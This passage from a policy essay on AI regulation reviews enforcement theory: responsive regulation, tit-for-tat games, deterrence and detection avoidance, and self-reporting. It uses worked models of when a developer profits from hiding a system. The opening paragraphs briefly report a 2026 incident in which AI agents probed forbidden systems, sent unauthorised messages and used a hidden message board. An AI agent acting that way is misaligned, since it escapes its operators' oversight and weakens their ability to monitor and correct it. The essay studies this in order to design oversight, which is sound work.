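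Firms also can't report what their managers don't know. The leaders who handled the July outage didn't know about the message board, though a team had seen an agent using it in late May. If those leaders had written a summary of internal risks at the end of June, they could have left the board out in good faith, so higher penalties for false statements would not have helped.

Even so, written filings can be useful later. Part of California's case is that OpenAI misled the public when it described its test environments as secure and closely monitored. A signed filing would commit a company more firmly than a blog post, and prosecutors could compare it with the facts once they came out. But something other than the filing has to bring those facts out. In this case, it was Hugging Face noticing an intruder.

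Inspection could do the same job without waiting for a victim. OpenAI keeps records of its agents' actions and written reasoning, and after the attack it used them to measure how often models had probed forbidden systems or sent unauthorised messages. An inspector with the same access could repeat the search and compare the result with what the company had filed. METR and Redwood did some of this work, but with OpenAI's agreement. The company later dismissed three safety employees, including its contact for the two groups, for allegedly sharing confidential information with outside evaluators. It says they mishandled sensitive information. An inspector with a legal right of access would depend much less on the company's goodwill.

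The right to see records is of little use if a firm doesn't create them. A law that punished developers only for failing to report incidents they knew about would give them a reason to monitor their internal tests less closely. To avoid this, legislators would have to require monitoring as well as reporting.

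## The view that enforcement should respond to how firms behave

A developer that monitors its own tests will eventually find something it would rather not report, and whether it does will depend partly on how it expects officials to respond. Suing over every incident encourages firms to stay silent, but if officials never act on reports, a firm risks nothing by omitting an incident. Supporters of responsive regulation conclude that officials should start with persuasion, then become tougher or gentler depending on how the firm behaves.

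The idea comes from Ayres and Braithwaite's *Responsive Regulation* (1992), which draws on fieldwork in mines, drug companies and nursing homes. *Consequences of Tit‐for‐Tat Enforcement* calls their approach arguably the most influential recent model of regulatory enforcement. The idea long predates AI regulation, and the evidence for it comes from other fields.

### The enforcement pyramid

Ayres and Braithwaite picture a regulator's options as a pyramid, with the steps that officials use most often at the base. In their main example, which might suit workplace safety or pollution, officials who find a breach go through these steps:

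1. They explain the problem and try to persuade the firm to fix it.
2. If nothing changes, they send a warning letter.
3. They impose a civil fine.
4. They prosecute.
5. They shut the plant or suspend the firm's licence.
6. They revoke the licence permanently.

Most firms should never get past the first step or two, and officials ease off when a firm starts to comply.

Persuasion comes first partly because it takes fewer resources than punishment. According to the book, a highly punitive mining inspectorate would spend more time in court than in mines. Executives' motives are another reason. Executives told Braithwaite that they cared about obeying the law as well as making money, and he believed many of them, though some admitted to widespread lawbreaking in their companies. Officials who treat executives who want to comply as crooks lose their goodwill and encourage whole industries to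 organise against the rules.

The argument most relevant to concealment is that friendly inspectors learned far more than those who arrived as tough enforcers. Some coal-mine safety directors took the inspector aside, explained that head office had refused to pay for a repair, and pointed out the files that proved it. In nursing homes in the United States and Australia, inspectors rarely left without a useful tip from staff. Inspectors of AI systems would need the same kind of help from the developers' employees. But Ayres and Braithwaite also want inspectors to use these tips against the people responsible, and managers who saw that happen might well tell their staff to say less.

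Persuasion fails if officials have no power to punish. A firm that cares only about profit will exploit a regulator that never punishes, and even a firm that means to comply can save money by dragging out the negotiations. Officials must also be willing to carry out the punishment they threaten. A broadcasting regulator whose only power is to take a television station off the air can hardly use it except for an extraordinary offence, and the station knows this. Very stringent laws can therefore lead to less regulation in practice. The "corporate death penalty" in the Sanders-Casar bill may have this weakness, because a government might hesitate to dissolve a major developer over one borderline model.

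The book's remedy is a severe sanction at the top with many smaller ones beneath it. The evidence for the severe sanction is thin. Braithwaite and a colleague classified 96 Australian agencies and found that one group almost never used its enormous powers, such as the Reserve Bank's power to take over other banks. They could not tell from their data whether these agencies got better results than the rest.

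### The enforcement game

The political scientist John Scholz supplied much of the theory behind the pyramid. In *Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement* (1984), he imagines a firm that can cooperate or evade and a regulator that can be flexible or strict. Each cell below gives the yearly cut in pollution, which the regulator wants to be large, and the firm's yearly cost. He based two of the outcomes (cooperative and flexible, evasive and strict) loosely on real cases in California and invented the other two.

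| | Regulator is flexible | Regulator is strict |
|---|---|---|
| Firm cooperates | 100 tons; $2 million | 125 tons; $4 million |
| Firm evades | 50 tons; $1 million | 75 tons; $3 million |

A cooperative firm and a flexible regulator do well because the firm can find a cheaper way to cut pollution than the equipment the rules require. If the regulator then insists on the equipment as well, the firm pays for both.

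In a single encounter, the firm saves $1 million by evading and the regulator gains 25 tons by being strict, whatever the other side does. So they end up with 75 tons at a cost of $3 million, although both would prefer 100 tons at $2 million. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best individual choice leaves both worse off.

Repeated encounters can change the result if the regulator plays tit for tat, which means starting out flexible and then responding in kind to the firm's last move. A firm that always evades then saves $1 million in the first year and loses $1 million every year after, compared with a firm that cooperates. Let *w* be the value today of a dollar the firm receives next year. The future losses are worth *w*/(1 − *w*) million dollars today, which exceeds the first year's gain if *w* is above 0.5. Scholz put *w* at about 0.8 for an average industrial company,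 so evading would gain the firm $1 million now but lead to later losses worth $4 million today.

The general condition also covers firms that alternate between cooperation and evasion, and firms that are deciding whether to return to compliance after an evasion. The firm's payoff is *t* for evading a flexible regulator, *r* for cooperating with one, *p* for evading a strict regulator and *s* for cooperating with one. The condition is that *w* exceeds both (*t* − *r*)/(*r* − *s*) and (*p* − *s*)/(*t* − *p*). With the numbers in the table, both fractions are 0.5.

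This assumes that the regulator learns what the firm did. Scholz represents uncertainty as a longer round, because the regulator can't respond until it knows. If finding out takes two years, *w* falls from 0.8 to 0.64. By the same arithmetic, it falls to about 0.51 after three years and 0.41 after four, by which point the firm does better by evading. If the regulator never finds out, the firm has an incentive to cheat. Tit for tat can therefore discourage concealment only where officials have some other way of discovering it.

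### Harrington's two groups

*Regulatory dealing* describes a related puzzle about the US Environmental Protection Agency. According to the paper, firms often comply even though the agency rarely pursues the violations it observes and the expected penalty for a firm it does pursue is small compared with the cost of complying.

In 1988, the economist Winston Harrington offered a model to explain why firms comply. The regulator puts firms with good records in one group and firms with bad records in another, where it inspects more often and fines more heavily. Firms move between the groups according to what inspectors find. A firm in the bad group therefore has reason to comply, both to avoid the fine and to return to the group with fewer inspections and lower fines.

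An invented example shows how much difference this can make. Suppose that complying costs $100,000 a year and the law caps fines at $80,000. If the regulator inspected every firm every year and treated them all alike, each would rather pay the fine than comply. Suppose instead that the regulator sorts firms into a good group and a bad group. It inspects firms in the good group about once every four years and doesn't fine them, but moves any violator it finds to the bad group. It inspects firms in the bad group every year, fines violators $80,000, and returns a firm to the good group after four years without a violation.

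A firm in the bad group that never complies pays $80,000 a year indefinitely. If it complies for four years, it spends $400,000 and can then go back to evading in the good group for about four years at no cost, an average of $50,000 a year. This is cheaper, even if the firm discounts future costs at Scholz's rate. About half the firms will therefore be complying at any time, and none will pay a fine. A longer stay in the bad group would raise compliance further, up to the point where firms stopped complying and paid the fines instead.

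The threat of closer inspection matters for AI because legislators have set low caps on some fines. A large developer may not fear California's $1 million penalty, but it might fear several years of close inspection. To make that threat, California would first need inspections whose frequency it could adjust.

*An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement* (Cason and Gangadharan, 2006) reports a laboratory experiment in which participants moved between two such groups. Their compliance changed less sharply in response to the incentives than the model predicted, which the researchers attribute to the limits of people's reasoning.

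Some evidence also counts against concentrating on firms with bad records. Shimshack and Ward (2018) found that, under the US Clean Water Act, an extra sanction deterred ten times as many violations when regulators aimed it at infrequent violators. Threatening these firms took few resources because regulators seldom had to carry out the threat, and the firms weren't much more afraid of punishment than others. *Regulatory dealing* proposes a different explanation for the original puzzle, in which the agency tolerates some violations in return for better compliance elsewhere. If that is right, low fines may be part of a bargain rather than a sign that officials are targeting firms with bad records.

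### Tests of responsive enforcement

Much of the evidence concerns the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety agency. Gray and Scholz (1989), in *A Behavioral Approach to Compliance*, matched OSHA's inspection records with injury records from 6,842 manufacturing plants for 1979 to 1985. They estimated that 10% more inspections with penalties would reduce accidents by 2%. A further analysis of these data, *Do OSHA Inspections Reduce Injuries?*, found that injuries at a plant fell by 22% after an inspection that led to a penalty, and found no effect from inspections without one.

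The size of the fine made little difference. Scholz (1997), in *Enforcement Policy and Corporate Misconduct*, suggests that fines worked mainly by drawing managers' attention to hazards they had overlooked and would have wanted to fix anyway. That explanation doesn't fit concealment well, because a developer that hides a valuable model has not overlooked it. OSHA's fines were also very small, so they are little guide to how a company would react to one of several hundred million dollars.

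Scholz's *Cooperative Regulatory Enforcement and the Politics of Administrative Effectiveness* (1991) is closer to a test of the pyramid because it compared more and less cooperative OSHA enforcement across states. It found that cooperation increased enforcement's effect on injury rates. The cooperative strategy used punishment less often but more intensively. This supports the pyramid, although states that chose to cooperate may have differed from the others in ways that also affected safety.

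Inspections may become less effective over time. Gray and Mendeloff (2002), in *The Declining Effects of OSHA Inspections on Manufacturing Injuries*, applied the same method to three periods. An inspection with a penalty reduced injuries by about 15% in 1979–85, by 8% in 1987–91 and by a statistically insignificant 1% in 1992–98. They could not explain the decline. Results from California were more encouraging. Researchers there studied workplaces in hazardous industries to which the state's agency had assigned inspections at random. Capital & Main reports that injury claims fell by 9.4% over the four years after an inspection, compared with similar workplaces that had none. Random selection makes this good evidence that inspections work, but the study doesn't show whether inspectors should begin with persuasion.

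The OSHA studies are limited as evidence about hiding because the national figures come from a survey in which workplaces report their own injuries. A plant that responded to a fine by recording fewer of its injuries would look safer. Compensation claims are probably harder for an employer to suppress, since injured workers would lose money by not filing them.

In Australia, Nielsen and Parker examined responsive regulation more directly in *Testing responsive regulation in regulatory enforcement*. They asked firms how an agency had reacted to them during an investigation, and how the firms had reacted in turn. They found little sign that the agency played tit for tat. Where it did, there was a small amount of evidence that firms behaved better, but none that their attitudes improved. A more conciliatory approach, based on repairing harm and relationships, had clearer effects on attitudes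 but none on behaviour.

Parker and Nielsen have also studied how businesses see Australia's competition regulator, which has encouraged and sometimes forced firms to set up internal compliance programmes. *An Empirical Study of the Implementation of Trade Practices Compliance Systems* reports their survey of 999 of the country's largest businesses about these programmes. Elsewhere, they found that firms that saw the regulator as both strong and fair managed compliance better and had better attitudes towards it. Only a minority of firms saw the regulator that way. Together, the Australian findings suggest that responsive enforcement can help but that agencies find it difficult to do, or at least to do in a way that firms notice.

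The Australian Taxation Office adopted the pyramid as official policy in the late 1990s, calling it the Compliance Model. Shover, Job and Carroll, in *Organisational capacity for responsive regulation*, studied its trial among small building firms, which targeted cash income missing from the books. This setting is closer to AI than a factory is, because the tax office was looking for something that taxpayers had deliberately hidden. Success is also hard to measure in this setting. An increase in declared income would not show how much cash remained hidden, and the office had launched a wider campaign against the cash economy only months earlier, so the campaign's effects would be hard to separate from the model's.

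### Objections and replies

Tit for tat needs repeated contact, and many firms rarely meet an inspector. Scholz's 1984 article cites 1,515 sites per OSHA inspector, compared with 63 per inspector in California's milk and dairy division. Ayres and Braithwaite reply that a regulator can make an example of one stubborn firm, because word will quickly reach the rest of the industry. Shimshack and Ward (2002), who studied water pollution from US pulp and paper mills, also argue that penalising one firm may make the regulator more credible to all the firms it regulates.

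Firms may also receive mixed signals. In *Enforcement Policy and Corporate Misconduct*, Scholz suggests that a range of moderate penalties can keep a misunderstanding from escalating into a lasting conflict, but warns that cooperation is difficult when several agencies have authority over the same firm, because one strict prosecutor can undermine the others' efforts to cooperate. OpenAI's experience in 2026 shows how this might happen. A developer might trust the Californian office that receives its incident reports and still worry that an attorney general, in California or Alabama, will use the same facts against it. Political pressure can have a similar effect, since agencies tend to crack down on all firms after a well-publicised disaster, including those that had cooperated.

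Officials who depend on good relations with an industry may come to serve it, which scholars call regulatory capture. To guard against this, Ayres and Braithwaite would let outside groups, such as unions and consumer associations, compete for a seat in negotiations. Braithwaite writes in *Responsive regulation*, an online summary of the theory, that without a third party, "regulation will be captured and corrupted by money power". However, outside groups may want more punishment than a cooperative strategy allows. Scholz's study of the states found that the intended beneficiaries of safety policy opposed cooperation and sabotaged it. In AI, an outside group would also face the problem that developers' most important reports are confidential.

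A warning is a poor first response to a breach that could kill many people. Some regulators have responded to this problem by inverting the pyramid. Regulatory Frontlines' *Responsive regulation (3)* (2020) describes officials who enforced new energy-efficiency requirements strictly at first, then became more flexible once they knew how firms were behaving. But regulators who start strictly lose some of the information that friendly inspectors obtain. AI regulators could avoid part of this loss by treating the danger and the disclosure separately. For example, they might suspend a dangerous model immediately but impose a lower penalty, or none, on the firm that reported it.

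The pyramid also begins only after officials have found a breach. Baldwin and Black (2008) observe in *Really responsive regulation* that researchers know a good deal about how inspectors negotiate once they are on site. A developer that successfully conceals a model never reaches that stage.

### "Trust but verify" in AI

California's approach to AI shares some features with the pyramid. The California Report on Frontier AI Policy set out the principle of "trust but verify" in 2025, and SB 53 put much of it into law. Developers design their own precautions, and the state checks their claims. Ziosi and colleagues present this as a response to the dilemma that governments may entrench bad policies if they act too early but leave people exposed to serious risks if they wait.

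Ayres and Braithwaite proposed a similar approach, called enforced self-regulation, as a step between leaving an industry alone and issuing detailed commands. A firm writes its own rules, the government approves them, and officials enforce them if the firm doesn't. SB 53 leaves out the approval. Also, "trust but verify" applies equally to well-behaved and badly behaved firms, whereas under the pyramid officials would check a firm more closely after it had misled them. The two approaches would work well together. A regulator could check every developer occasionally and, as in Harrington's model, check a developer much more often if an earlier summary had turned out to be wrong.

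California has few enforcement options between mild and severe ones. Officials can talk to a developer or seek a small fine, and the next step in OpenAI's case was a lawsuit under general business law. The FRONTIER Act would come much closer to a full enforcement pyramid, with outside verifiers, daily fines, temporary suspensions and criminal penalties for wilful violations. Officials could start with a small response and still credibly threaten a severe one. The bill's supporters could fairly argue that this makes it better suited to cooperation than California's milder law.

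Repeated contact should be easier in AI than in most industries. There are only a few large developers, they release models often, and California normally receives a summary of internal risks from each of them every quarter. A small team of officials could know all of these companies well. But the quarterly reports count as rounds of Scholz's game only if officials can tell whether they are true. Ziosi and colleagues accept that California still needs to improve its ability to evaluate and to ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

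The speed of AI development may also make a developer care less about the future. Scholz's manufacturer expected to face the same agency for decades, but a developer might believe that its next model will put it permanently ahead of its rivals, and its *w* could then be far below 0.8. Such a firm would have little reason to protect its reputation with regulators, and it might also have the most dangerous model to hide.

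## A model of when hiding pays

Opponents of strict AI rules tend to picture a developer that can't afford to comply, while supporters picture one that expects to get away with ignoring the law. In a simple model of a single firm's choice, the outcome depends heavily on which picture is right.

In *Crime and Punishment* (1974, first published in 1968), the economist Gary Becker assumed that people break the law when they expect to gain more from it than from any other use of their time and resources. For someone indifferent to risk, breaking a rule is worthwhile when the gain exceeds the expected penalty, *ps*, where *p* is the detection probability (the chance that officials discover the breach) and *s* is the penalty. For example, a 10% chance of a $1 million fine is an expected penalty of $100,000. Becker meant the theory to cover tax evasion and white-collar offences as well as violent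 crime.

Tax evasion is closer to the AI case than theft is, because a taxpayer can comply and keep most of the income. In *An Evasive Topic*, Sandmo restates a model of evasion that he and Michael Allingham published in 1972. A taxpayer pays tax at rate *t* on reported income and a higher penalty rate, *θ*, on any hidden income that the tax office discovers. If the probability of discovery is *p*, hiding at least some income pays when *t* is greater than *pθ*. With a penalty rate twice the tax rate, hiding pays whenever *p* is below one half. Tax offices audit far fewer than half of taxpayers, so the model seems to imply that nearly everyone cheats. According to Sandmo, one reason they don't is that employers report wages directly to the tax office, which makes *p* almost 1 for most people's main income.

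An AI developer with a new system can use it openly, use it secretly or give it up. Let *b* be what the firm gains from the system and *k* the compliance cost, which includes delay and any uses that the rule forbids. Let *e* be the concealment cost, meaning what the firm spends to lower the chance that officials find out. Then:

- Using the system openly is worth *b* − *k*.
- Using it secretly is worth *b* − *e* − *ps* on average.
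- Giving it up is worth nothing.

The firm hides the system when *e* + *ps*, the total cost of hiding, is less than both *k* and *b*. This assumes that the firm cares only about the average outcome and keeps its gain even if officials catch it. Any sales the firm loses by hiding the system add to the cost of hiding.

People who warn about strict rules mostly worry that *k* will rise, while those who blame weak rules think *p* and *s* are too low. Both can be right about the same firm, so the values of *k*, *p* and *s* matter.

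### A worked example

Suppose a system is worth $100 million to its developer. The firm can conceal it lightly, which costs $5 million and carries a 30% chance of detection, or heavily, which costs $28 million and carries a 10% chance. If the penalty is $100 million, the expected cost is $35 million (5 + 30) for light concealment and $38 million (28 + 10) for heavy concealment, so the firm would choose light concealment if it hid the system at all. It would comply if compliance cost $20 million, but hide the system if compliance cost $50 million.

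The second of these firms, with a compliance cost of 50, responds to changes in enforcement as follows:

| Penalty | Cost of light concealment | Cost of heavy concealment | Cost of complying | The firm's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 35 | 38 | 50 | Light concealment |
| 200 | 65 | 48 | 50 | Heavy concealment |
| 250 | 80 | 53 | 50 | Openness |
| 100, with both detection probabilities 0.3 higher | 65 | 68 | 50 | Openness |

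If the penalty doubles to 200, the firm hides its system more thoroughly instead of complying. The chance that officials find the system falls from 30% to 10%, so the firm's expected penalty falls from 30 to 20. Heavy concealment costs more than complying only when the penalty exceeds 220. If only light concealment were available, a penalty just above 150 would be enough to make the firm comply.

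### When a heavier penalty backfires

Becker's argument implies that a government can save by raising fines and inspecting less, because inspections cost money and fines cost almost nothing. That is awkward for anyone who wants officials to learn about hidden activity. Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Public Enforcement of Law*, give the example of a $4,000 fine with a 25% chance of detection. Raising the fine to $10,000 and lowering the chance to 10% keeps the expected fine at $1,000 but requires far fewer inspectors. If offenders are indifferent to risk, the best fine in this basic theory is therefore the largest one possible.

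Malik's *Avoidance, Screening and Optimum Enforcement* (1990) showed that this need not hold when offenders can spend money to reduce their chances of getting caught. A larger fine gives them a reason to spend more, and society gains nothing from that spending. In *Detection Avoidance* (2006), the legal scholar Chris Sanchirico states the general principle that a penalty discourages a violation but also encourages those who still commit it to work harder to hide it. Sanchirico complains that theories of enforcement had largely ignored the second effect, although it is familiar from corporate scandals.

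What a regulator sees depends on how many firms respond in each way. Imagine 100 firms like the one in the example, except that their compliance costs range evenly from 0 to 100. With a penalty of 100, hiding costs 35, so 35 firms are open and 65 hide. Officials catch 30% of the hidden firms, about 20, and so know of about 55 systems in total. When the penalty passes 115, heavy concealment becomes the cheaper method and the total drops to about 46. It then rises again as the penalty grows. With a penalty of 200, 48 firms are open and officials catch about 5 of the 52 that hide, for a total of about 53. With a penalty of 250, the total is about 58. So a moderate increase in penalties can reduce the number of systems officials know of, while a large one can increase it. The numbers are invented, but this pattern can arise wherever firms can pay for a thorough method of concealment.

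A heavier penalty does not make an open firm hide in any of these cases, because with the compliance cost fixed, a larger *s* can only make hiding more expensive. The claim that heavy penalties drive firms to hide therefore needs another assumption, most likely that open firms may have to pay the penalties too.

*Unexpected Effects of Expected Sanctions* (Dari-Mattiacci and Raskolnikov, 2020) studies a related problem, in which officials make mistakes and firms can leave the regulated activity. In its example, officials misjudge one participant in four. Doubling the penalty raises the share who comply from half to all among participants with a lot to gain from the activity. Among those with less to gain, a quarter took part and complied before the increase, and all leave after it. If this second group makes up more than two thirds of the total, doubling the penalty reduces the number who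 comply.

Adding a similar risk to the AI example is enough to make a firm hide. Suppose complying costs only 10, but an open firm has a 20% chance of paying the full penalty anyway, because the rule is vague or because officials with access to its records find a lapse. With a penalty of 100, openness costs 10 + 20 = 30, less than the 35 it costs to hide. With a penalty of 200, openness costs 10 + 40 = 50, while heavy concealment costs 48, so the firm hides. A heavier penalty has this effect when open firms are more likely to pay it than hidden firms are. This is probably the best theoretical argument that penalties themselves cause concealment. It applies most clearly to broadly worded laws, such as a general duty of care, and it supports clearer duties or protection for honest mistakes at least as strongly as it supports lower fines.

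A heavier penalty can also encourage further violations by firms that already hide. Nussim and Tabbach (2009), in *Deterrence and avoidance*, found that more punishment or enforcement may increase crime when offenders can avoid detection. The example shows one way this could happen. Suppose a hidden firm could break the rule a little further, adding a tenth to the penalty it would face. This adds 3 to the expected penalty when the penalty is 100, but only 2 when it is 200, because the heavy concealment the firm has bought also covers the extra breach.

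### Better detection compared with larger fines

Raising both detection probabilities by 0.3, with the penalty still at 100, increases the cost of hiding from 35 to 65. Of the 100 firms, 65 would then be open, and officials would catch 60% of the other 35, so they would know about 86 systems. A penalty of 370 would also raise the cost of hiding to 65 with no change in detection, but the firms that still hid would use heavy concealment, and officials would know about only 69 systems.

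This comparison leaves out the cost of better detection, which might be high. It also assumes firms can't counter detection, when they might respond to more inspectors by developing better ways to hide. *Optimal Fines under Announced and Surprise Inspections* cites a reply to Malik based on the opposite effect, in which reducing monitoring makes hiding less worthwhile and may restore the case for the largest possible fine. In the example, a regulator could double the penalty to 200 and halve both detection probabilities. The two methods would again cost 35 and 38, and each firm would behave exactly as before. But officials would catch 15% of the hidden systems, down from 30%, so a government that wants to learn what AI systems can do would find out half as much about the hidden ones, even though deterrence is unchanged.

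### Why a ban needs a much larger penalty

Because a firm can't obey a ban and keep its system, complying costs it the whole gain, *b*. To deter hiding, the penalty must raise the expected cost of hiding to at least *b*. In the example, heavy concealment costs 28 and has a 10% chance of detection, so the penalty must be at least (100 − 28)/0.1 = 720. A penalty just above 220 was enough under the rule that cost the firm 50 to follow. If the system were worth $1 billion to its developer, a ban would need a penalty of $9.72 billion to deter hiding.

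An underenforced ban gives the regulator very little information. With a penalty of 250, all 100 firms would hide, including those that could have complied with a milder rule at almost no cost, and officials would know about only 10 systems. With a penalty above 720, every firm would give up its system rather than hide it. In practice the shift would be more gradual, because some firms have more to gain than others. As the penalty rose, the last firms still hiding would be those with the most valuable systems, which may also be the most capable.

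Supporters of a ban can reply that they have penalties far larger than 720 in mind, but these deter a firm only if it believes the threat. Dissolving a company worth $10 billion would cost its owners 10,000 in the units of the example, and even a 10% chance of that would outweigh a gain of 100. But if the managers thought there was only a one-in-twenty chance that officials would dissolve the company after discovering the system, the penalty would average 500, and heavy concealment would still pay.

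### When a violator comes forward

Kaplow and Shavell (1991), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, asked when a firm that has broken a rule would tell the authorities, and what the government would gain. In their model, people who report a breach pay a penalty *r*, and officials don't investigate them. People who stay silent pay *s* if officials examine them, which happens with probability *p*. A violator who is indifferent to risk reports if and only if *r* is at most *ps*.

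Their main theorem follows from setting *r* equal to *ps*. The expected penalty for breaking the rule is then the same as it was before the government offered the lower penalty, so the same people break it. But they all now report, and officials need to examine only people who haven't reported a violation. If *c* is the cost of one examination and *F* is the share of people whom the penalty deters, spending per person falls from *pc* to *pcF*, a saving of (1 − *F*)*pc*.

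Suppose that a regulator examines 30 out of 100 firms at a cost of $1 million each and fines violators $100 million. Forty firms gain enough from breaking the rule to do so despite the expected penalty of $30 million. If the regulator offers to accept $30 million from any firm that reports itself, all 40 will report. It then examines 30% of the other 60 firms, or 18, and saves $12 million without weakening deterrence. It must keep examining firms that don't report, because otherwise violators would have no reason to report themselves.

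People who dislike risk will pay somewhat more than *ps* to avoid the uncertainty, which makes the scheme even more attractive. Kaplow and Shavell also show that it keeps its advantage when officials sometimes reach the wrong conclusion. Violators also spend less on avoiding detection under such a scheme, a benefit that Robert Innes identified and Rablen and Samuel (2021) note in *Self-reporting and Market Structure*. But Rablen and Samuel also find that self-reporting can go along with lower compliance, because the regulator's cheapest policy changes. If examining a large firm costs no more than examining a small one, this happens in concentrated markets, such as frontier AI. If the cost grows with the size of the firm, it happens in competitive markets instead.

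Kaplow and Shavell's violator has already committed the harmful act and keeps the gain from it. An AI developer reporting a past incident may be in a similar position, but one that reveals a hidden system must then follow the rule and pay the compliance cost. It will come forward only if the penalty for doing so plus the compliance cost, *r* + *k*, is at most the expected cost of hiding, *e* + *ps*. If complying costs 50 and hiding costs 35, waiving the penalty isn't enough, and the government would have to pay the firm 15 to come forward. If better detection raises the cost of hiding to 65, the government can charge a penalty of up to 15 and the firm will still come forward.

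A firm that faced a hiding cost of 65 from the start would never have hidden. Lower penalties for firms that disclose hidden systems are most useful when conditions have changed since the firm chose to hide, for example because detection has improved. Without a reduction, the firm would have to pay the full 100 for its past breach plus 50 to comply, so it would stay hidden even though it would now prefer to operate openly. Under a ban, the firm has even less reason to come forward, because it would give up its whole gain.

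Money already spent on concealment makes this problem worse. Suppose a firm has paid 28 for heavy concealment when the penalty rises from 200 to 250. It can't recover the 28, so staying hidden costs it only the expected penalty of 25, half the cost of complying. If the penalty had gone straight from 100 to 250, the same firm would have chosen openness. If concealment is mostly an upfront expense, governments that raise penalties in small steps may leave some firms hidden that would have chosen openness after a single large increase.

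### Keeping a reason to stop

The economist George Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, offered another reason not to punish every offence as heavily as possible. If a thief loses a hand for taking $5, he might as well take $5,000. Stigler used the term "marginal deterrence" for discouraging offenders from committing a worse offence, which requires penalties that rise with the seriousness of the offence. Polinsky and Shavell add that officials can also achieve it by looking harder for the worst offences. But they warn that making room for steep increases may mean setting the lowest penalties too low to deter anyone.

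In AI, the small offence might be a late report and the large one a cover-up. Suppose a developer misses a deadline by accident. If the penalty for lateness is 100, the same as for hiding a system, admitting the mistake costs 100 for certain and concealing it lightly costs 35. If the penalty for lateness is 10, the firm does better by admitting the mistake. Daily fines, like those in the FRONTIER Act, give a firm a reason to stop sooner, but they also make a breach more expensive to admit the longer it lasts. After 200 days at $1 million a day, a firm that confessed would owe 200 unless officials reduced the fine, while heavy concealment would cost 48.

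A government could instead add a penalty for concealment. In a 1995 draft paper, Stanley argues that if officials can cheaply determine how much an offender concealed, penalties should rise with the amount. In the example, when the basic penalty is 200, an extra penalty of just over 20 for heavy concealment would bring the firm into the open. Sanchirico is sceptical because such a penalty gives offenders a new reason to hide the concealment too. He prefers investigative methods that make a cover-up harder to sustain by exploiting people's limited ability to keep a false story straight and the fragility of their agreements to stay silent. Tabbach and Nussim, in *Controlling Avoidance*, likewise find that where it is feasible to regulate avoidance in advance, for instance by taxing it, doing so reduces the incentive to avoid. In the example, raising the cost of heavy concealment from 28 to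 31 would also bring the firm into the open.

### What the model leaves out

A firm that is caught hiding can lose customers, investors and staff as well as paying a fine. If discovery would cost it 150 in lost business on top of a penalty of 100, the firm behaves as if the penalty were 250 and stays in the open. Sandmo allows for this by adding social stigma to the original tax model. He also considers taxpayers whose conscience troubles them even if nobody finds out they cheated. Stigma and conscience both help explain why people comply when cheating seems profitable. But concern for reputation can also discourage openness, because any business a firm loses by reporting its own failure counts as part of *r*, and no regulator can waive that loss.

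The model also treats a company as one person, when it is many. Polinsky and Shavell point out that a firm may be unable to control employees through pay cuts or dismissal alone, which can justify threatening individuals with prison. An engineer who might go to prison for a project that mainly benefits shareholders will weigh the risk differently from the board. Each person who knows about a hidden system is a possible source for investigators, so detection probably becomes more likely as the project grows. Some concealment, though, involves no decision by the firm. OpenAI's security leaders, for example, couldn't have weighed whether to hide a message board they didn't know about.

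Firms have to guess the detection probability. Sandmo stresses that a taxpayer's behaviour depends on how likely detection seems, and some evidence suggests that people greatly overestimate it. In the original example, with a penalty of 100 and a compliance cost of 50, the firm would comply if it overestimated both probabilities by 0.2. AI developers have almost no enforcement record to learn from, so their guesses could be too high or too low, and a regulator's first few cases could change them considerably. Attitudes to risk matter as well. Becker noted a widespread belief that the chance of conviction deters people more than the severity of punishment. In his theory, this is true only of offenders who like taking risks. Some founders of AI companies may like risk more than their lawyers do.

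Legal caps and a firm's wealth both limit how well penalties deter hiding. Under New York's $1 million cap for a first violation, light concealment would cost only 5.3 in the example, so developers who obey such a law must find compliance cheap or care about something besides the fine. A penalty of 300, roughly the EU's maximum for a firm with a turnover of €10 billion, would raise the cost of hiding to 58. But a start-up with assets of 150 can't pay a fine of 250, so it would choose heavy concealment at a cost of 43, while a richer company with the same system would comply. Large fines therefore work better on the big developers that regulators already know about than on the small, secretive labs that critics of a pause expect to appear.

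The simple model also implies that raising the compliance cost can only increase hiding, but the theory of tax evasion is less definite. Sandmo shows that a higher tax rate makes evasion more rewarding but leaves taxpayers poorer, which may make them less willing to gamble. A small AI firm with high compliance costs might likewise avoid a gamble that could bankrupt it. In *Catch Laffer If You Can* (2025), Distefano and Reito model evasion as a contest in which the taxpayer tries to conceal income and the tax agency tries to find it. In their model, evasion always occurs at fairly low tax rates, and may then fall and rise again as the rate increases.

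## Whether the rules leave lawful ways to stay unseen

A developer may find it cheaper to arrange its work so that the rule doesn't apply than to comply openly or hide. Suppose this lawful avoidance costs the developer *a*. It carries no risk of a penalty because it breaks no rule. The developer will choose avoidance whenever *a* is less than each of the compliance cost, the total cost of hiding and the value of the system.

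In the running example, light concealment costs $35 million. If lawful avoidance costs $30 million, a firm that can comply for $20 million will comply. If stricter duties raise its compliance cost to $50 million, it will avoid the rule instead, and raising the penalty from $100 million to $250 million won't make it comply.

The size of *a* depends mainly on what brings a system under the rule. This trigger may be the release of a model, the amount of computation used to train it, or the firm's own judgement that the rule applies.

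Lawful avoidance, like moving systems abroad, can raise the visible share of systems even as officials learn less. It makes more sense to calculate that share from all systems of the kind that legislators wanted officials to know about.

### Rules that apply on release

The clearest example of a release trigger in Kwon and Casper's analysis is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a US Senate bill from September 2025. The bill would require developers of advanced systems to give the Department of Energy their code, training data and model weights on request, and would bar them from deploying a system without complying. But it defines "deploy" as releasing a system outside the developer's custody, so a firm that keeps its model in-house can't violate the ban. The bill has no other means of enforcement.

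Officials could still request the material if they knew which firms to ask, but Kwon and Casper describe a circular problem. To establish that the law covers a firm, officials need to know how much computation its models took, what they can do and how the firm uses them. But officials can compel the firm to disclose this only after establishing that it is covered. A company could run a very capable model for years, and officials would learn of it only if an employee told them or the company released the model. Kwon and Casper think this company would technically breach its duty to participate, so the case may be closer to concealment than to avoidance.

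The circle is less of an obstacle with well-known companies, because officials can question them without knowing about a particular model. In August 2026 the European Commission confirmed that it had sent formal requests for information to more than 30 AI providers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The circle is a bigger problem with developers that officials have never heard of, and with models that a known developer believes it can lawfully leave out of its answer.

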